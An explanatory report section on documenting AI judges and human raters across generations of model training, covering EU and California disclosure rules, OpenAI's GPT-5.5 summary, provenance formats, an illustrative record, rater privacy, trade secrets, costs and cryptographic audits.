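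Every node in the graph is a dataset, so judges and raters are not in it. For UltraFeedback, the graph leaves out GPT-4, which supplied every score, and the three students who checked some of GPT-4's verdicts. Li and colleagues do link UltraFeedback to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that prompt models to repeat popular misconceptions. They found 811 of those questions in UltraFeedback, so a model trained on it may have seen nearly the whole test.

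The links have the same limitation. Each one has a label for how the new dataset used the old one, and there are five labels:

- rewriting the questions
- having a stronger model write new reasoning for the same questions
- generating new questions and answers from old ones
- combining several sources
- copying material unchanged

None of them describes a model or a person scoring answers. When the documentation is vague, the agents may fall back on "copying".

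Someone could extend Li and colleagues' method by adding nodes for models, groups of raters and scoring instructions, and a sixth label for judging. The agents could fill in much of this for a well-documented project such as HelpSteer2. They could add nothing about GPT-4's raters, because the method can't recover anything that dataset creators left out or concealed. If Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on DeepSeek-R1's answers, as the behavioral tests suggest, the agents would miss that link unless Alibaba had written about it.

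### What the EU requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template for this summary. It covers all stages of training, including alignment, and developers of open models must complete it too.

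In the section on synthetic data, developers must report training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission gives AI feedback through reinforcement learning as an example. Developers must also name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data, and link to that model's summary if it has one. If all developers did this, a reader could trace a model to its teacher and then to the teacher's teacher, much as Li and colleagues' agents did with datasets.

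For other models, such as a company's unreleased ones, developers need only provide "information". This includes a general description of the model's training data, if they know it, but only where people need the description to exercise their legal rights or where omitting it would get around the template's other requirements.

The rules are less clear about judges. Developers don't have to report models that only "clean or enrich data". A reward model that filters out bad conversations, as NVIDIA's did, arguably cleans data. A judge that marks one of two existing answers as better arguably enriches data, although that is also a form of AI feedback. The phrase "another AI model" may also not cover models that grade their own answers during training, as Qwen3-32B did in the medical experiment.

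Developers report human ratings in a section for other sources, where the Commission mentions datasets that people labeled for the developer and human data from reinforcement learning. A short narrative is enough, so developers do not have to state how many raters they used, how they chose them, what instructions the raters received or how often the raters disagreed.

Public collections of human ratings are even easier to overlook. Developers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data they used of the same type, such as text. If HelpSteer2's 21,362 answers average 500 tokens each, they total about 11 million tokens. For a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion, about 28,000 times larger. The rule suits copyright, since a bigger dataset usually contains more people's work, but it is a poor guide to influence, as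 HelpSteer2's outsized role in training Nemotron-4 shows.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows what the template produces in practice. These are the entries that bear on a chain of judges:

| Topic | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Models that GPT-5.5 modifies | None |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl |
| Users' interactions with the model | Not used |
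| Users' interactions with other services | Used, with ChatGPT and Codex as examples |
| Models on the market that generated data | OpenAI's own models, "including GPT-5.4" |
| Other models that generated data | Specialized internal and third-party models, without names |
| Other sources, including human labels | Data that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals |

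The mention of GPT-5.4 is the most useful entry because it confirms that one generation supplied training data for the next. A reader has to check two parts of the form, because OpenAI correctly reports that GPT-5.5 is not a modified version of an earlier model, even though it was trained partly on data from one.

OpenAI did not link to a summary for GPT-5.4. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a list of all the summaries it can find. The list has an entry for GPT-5.4 Nano but none for GPT-5.4.

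OpenAI did not name a judge or reward model. It wrote that specialized models may generate examples for purposes such as instruction following and safety. That could include ranking answers, or it could mean only writing them, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.4 judged any of GPT-5.5's answers.

OpenAI did not describe a rater pool either. The professionals created data about "real-world knowledge work", but the company did not say how many there were or whether they compared answers. In 2022, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more about the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT than the EU now requires it to disclose for GPT-5.5.

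The entries on users are confusing because people mainly use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also raters, and the summary leaves unclear whether their votes counted.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

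Companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rule took effect. These include GPT-4.1, the judge for Olmo 3's preference data, and Qwen3-32B, the main teacher, which both came out in April 2025. If the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the developer may explain the gap instead.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Requests on these subjects are unlikely to reveal much about raters.

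More companies are now complying. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the lab had found 39 summaries by August 7. By early December the lab had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, and believed that another 46 models needed one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. Some of the grades from December were:

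| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The researchers complained in August about unclear language, including in the answers on synthetic data. But they grade companies against the law and the Commission's notice, and neither requires details about raters, so a developer could earn an A+ without disclosing whose preferences its model learned.

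The EU asks for more information in private. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fill in a documentation form and keep it for the AI Office. The form covers how they obtained and selected their data, including how they had it annotated and which models generated synthetic data. OpenAI has signed the code, so regulators may be able to learn things about GPT-5.5's judges that the public can't.

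### California's AB 2013 and the Transparency Index

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. Two of the topics are relevant to AI judges, namely the types of labels in any labeled data and whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Developers don't have to name the model that generated the data or describe the people who applied the labels, so the law reveals less about a chain of judges than the EU's template does.

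Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring precision about minor matters, such as the date a developer first used a dataset, while omitting how developers filter out dangerous material. The same criticism applies to ratings, since a developer has to report when it started using a set of them but not who gave them.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal court refused to suspend it in March 2026, and xAI appealed. CAIDP, which supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected the appeals court to rule by the end of the year. The ruling depends largely on how strictly the judges review the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lawfare notes that the standard they choose could affect other AI transparency laws.

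The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has no legal force but scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for disclosing how it acquires data, with methods that included human annotation and synthetic data. That point is easy to earn, since a company can get it by listing its methods without disclosing anything about the annotators.

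Information about one company's judges can also be spread over several documents. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The January 2026 post on Claude's values describes Claude ranking responses. A reader needs both documents to learn that people and models share the judging, and neither passage gives the proportion done by each.

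### Record formats that already exist

Several existing formats could hold a better record, though each was designed for a different job.

Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are lists of questions about why and how someone made a dataset, including who collected the data and what they were paid. CrowdWorkSheets, a 2022 proposal by Mark Díaz and colleagues, covers annotation in more detail, including how the developer chose annotators, instructed them and handled disagreement. This makes it the best available starting point for documenting raters. However, both formats describe a single dataset at a single time. A developer could complete a perfect CrowdWorkSheet for the first set of ratings, and someone studying the tenth generation of models would have no way to find it.

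PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013, is designed for exactly that problem. It describes history using three kinds of object: entities (such as files), activities (such as a training run) and agents (the people, organizations or software responsible). Fixed relations connect them. For a chain of judges, the entries might read:

- The labels for Model B came from labeling run 2.
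- Labeling run 2 used Judge A.
- Judge A came from training run 1.
- Training run 1 used the votes of rater pool 1.

A program can follow these entries back from Model B to the raters. PROV allows software to be an agent as well as an entity, so a developer might list Judge A only as the agent responsible for the labels and forget to record where Judge A came from. PROV also has no vocabulary for voting splits or scoring instructions, so developers would have to agree on extra fields.

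An AI bill of materials adapts the parts lists that software companies keep for security. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets. But a parts list describes what is in a product, and an AI judge is more like a tool used to make it. Unless the rules explicitly include judges, a developer could leave them out in good faith.

Developers can also digitally sign a model's files or documentation. Anyone can then check who signed them and whether they have changed since. A signature doesn't make a record more complete or show that what it says is true.

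### A sample record for three generations

Combining these formats is probably best, using PROV to connect the generations and questions like those in CrowdWorkSheets to describe the people. The following record, with invented names and numbers, covers a chain in which people's votes train Judge A, Judge A's labels train Model B, and Model B's verdicts train Model C. "Fresh" human labels are votes that people cast for a particular link in the chain, on answers from the model being trained at that link.

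| Field | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | People | Judge A, version 1.2 | Model B, version 2.0 |
| Model trained | Judge A, version 1.2 | Model B, version 2.0 | Model C, version 3.0 |
| Its base model | Base X, version 1.0 | Base X, version 1.1 | Base Y, version 1.0 |
| Instructions | Rater guide 4, attached | None (reward model) | Prompt 7, attached, with its six authors' roles |
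| Rater pool | 600 US contractors, chosen by a screening test | 150 US contractors, 60 of them from link 1 | 80 UK professionals, none from earlier links |
| Pairs judged | 20,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Fresh human labels | 20,000 (100%) | 4,000 (2%) | 1,500 (0.5%) |
| Human votes, five per pair | 5–0: 38%; 4–1: 33%; 3–2: 29% | 5–0: 36%; 4–1: 34%; 3–2: 30% | 5–0: 52%; 4–1: 29%; 3–2: 19% |
| Uncertainty of AI judge | Not applicable | Winner's probability below 60% on 27% of pairs | All eight runs agreed on 71% of pairs |
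| Labeling rule | Every vote kept | Higher score wins | Majority of eight runs |
| Data removed | 6% of votes, from 14 raters | None | 3% of pairs, for ties |
| AI judge's match with human majority | Not applicable | 79% | 74% |
| Link 1 pairs that this pool rated again | Not applicable | 1,000, same majority on 88% | 1,000, same majority on 71% |

The record gives exact version numbers, so a reader knows that the model produced in link 2, Model B version 2.0, is also the judge in link 3. If the developer had written only "Model B", the model could have been updated between the two steps, and nobody would have noticed that the entries described different versions.

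The row of human votes shows how divided people were, and the labeling rule shows that this information disappeared in link 2, where the higher score always won. The judge's uncertainty has a separate row because a model's consistency, such as Model B's 71% in link 3, doesn't measure agreement among people.

The AI judge's match with people fell from 79% in link 2 to 74% in link 3, and at least part of the drop may come from asking different people. The British professionals reversed the original majority on 29% of the old pairs, compared with 12% for the second pool. Without the last two rows, an auditor might conclude that the judging had deteriorated, because the drop is too large to blame on chance with this many pairs and people were more unanimous in link 3, which should have made the judge's task easier.

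The share of fresh labels also leaves out the influence of earlier raters. In link 3, people labeled only 0.5% of the pairs, but the 600 original raters still affected the rest through Judge A and Model B. The record shows this route and how narrow it is, but estimating how much influence passed along it would require the votes, weights and answers themselves, which the influence calculations use.

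### Protecting the raters

The most serious objection to such records is that they may compromise raters' privacy. Votes can reveal what raters think about religion, politics or sex, and replacing names with codes may not protect them. If a dataset shows that rater 212 is a nurse from a small town and includes their votes on 500 moral questions, a colleague might recognize them.

The usual reply is to publish totals for groups, as the sample record does, but totals can still leak information when groups are small. Suppose a developer reports that 5 of 8 raters from one region preferred answer A. One of them quits, and the next report shows 4 of 7. Anyone who knows who quit can tell that this person chose A.

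A developer can prevent this by reporting only on groups above a minimum size, such as 20 people, or by adding a small random error to each total. An error of one or two votes hardly matters when 60 of 100 people chose A, but it could turn 5 of 8 into a tie. Both methods remove the most information about small groups, whose views a chain of judges is most likely to lose. The developer could ask small groups for permission to publish more, or let an auditor study their votes in private. Random errors average out if the developer publishes many totals about the same people, so it should decide in advance which few totals to publish.

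A developer that withholds votes can still disclose the size of the pool, how it recruited the pool, the instructions and the overall rate of disagreement. These details reveal little about anyone in a pool of 600.

### Trade secrets

In its lawsuit, xAI argued that training datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that the law covers facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure for a broader reason: the public needs to understand systems that affect what it reads and hears.

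Commenting on the EU's plans, Open Future (2024) accepted that companies have some secrets but opposed using them as a blanket excuse when there are legitimate reasons for publishing. The European Commission compromised by requiring more detail about public datasets than about private ones. It also let developers keep secret exactly how they curate data and train models, which includes the instructions they give an AI judge.

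Companies have some reason to keep those instructions secret, because a competitor could copy a good scoring prompt in minutes. They have much less reason to withhold most of the sample record. A rival would gain little from learning that a company hired 600 raters who split 3–2 on 29% of pairs, and NVIDIA published similar details for HelpSteer2 while competing in the same market.

A developer can give an auditor confidential access to the valuable parts. The auditor reads the full instructions and votes but publishes only conclusions, such as whether the summary is accurate. The public has to trust the auditor, so it matters who chooses and pays them. The AI Office already has the legal power to demand information, which gives it an advantage over an auditor who depends on the company's cooperation.

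### Cost

Storing the answers and the judge's weights is cheap. The 300,000 pairs in link 3 contain 600,000 answers, which would take up 1.2 gigabytes at 500 tokens per answer and about four bytes per token. The weights of a judge with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Human ratings cost more. In link 3, five votes on each of 1,500 fresh pairs and 1,000 old ones make 12,500 votes, which would cost $25,000 at $2 each. That is very little for a company training a frontier model but a lot for a university group, and expert raters can cost many times more. A sensible rule could require everyone to document the ratings they already have, but only large companies to collect new ones.

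Reconstructing an old record is the most expensive option and sometimes impossible. The EU recognizes this by allowing gaps in the summaries for older models. For new models, the developer already has most of the information on the day it starts a labeling run, and a program could save it automatically.

### Statements that nobody can check

A developer could fill in every field of the sample record with false numbers. The AI Office may verify that a company has completed the template correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out checking individual works in the training data. Outside graders can judge only what a company has published.

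Cryptographic commitments offer a partial solution. On the day a developer finishes collecting votes, it adds a secret random string to the file, runs the result through a hash function, and publishes the short code this produces. If an auditor asks for the file three years later, the developer can't substitute a more flattering version, because changing even one vote would produce a completely different code. The random string keeps the code from revealing the votes. Without it, someone could guess a short record, such as a single vote for A or B, and test whether the code matched.

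Developers can also arrange the codes in a tree, which lets them reveal one record and prove that it belongs to the original file without showing the others. With 20,000 records, each proof needs only about 15 codes. A rater could use this proof to check that the company had recorded their vote correctly. An auditor could pick 60 records at random and ask the raters to confirm them. If 5% of the records were false, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record.

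A commitment proves that a file has not changed since a certain date, but a company could commit to invented votes from the start, so contacting raters matters. The commitment also doesn't prove that the company trained its judge on those votes and no others. To check that, an auditor would need to repeat the training, or at least rerun parts of it from saved copies and compare the results. This is realistic for a small reward model but very expensive for a frontier model that serves as its own judge.
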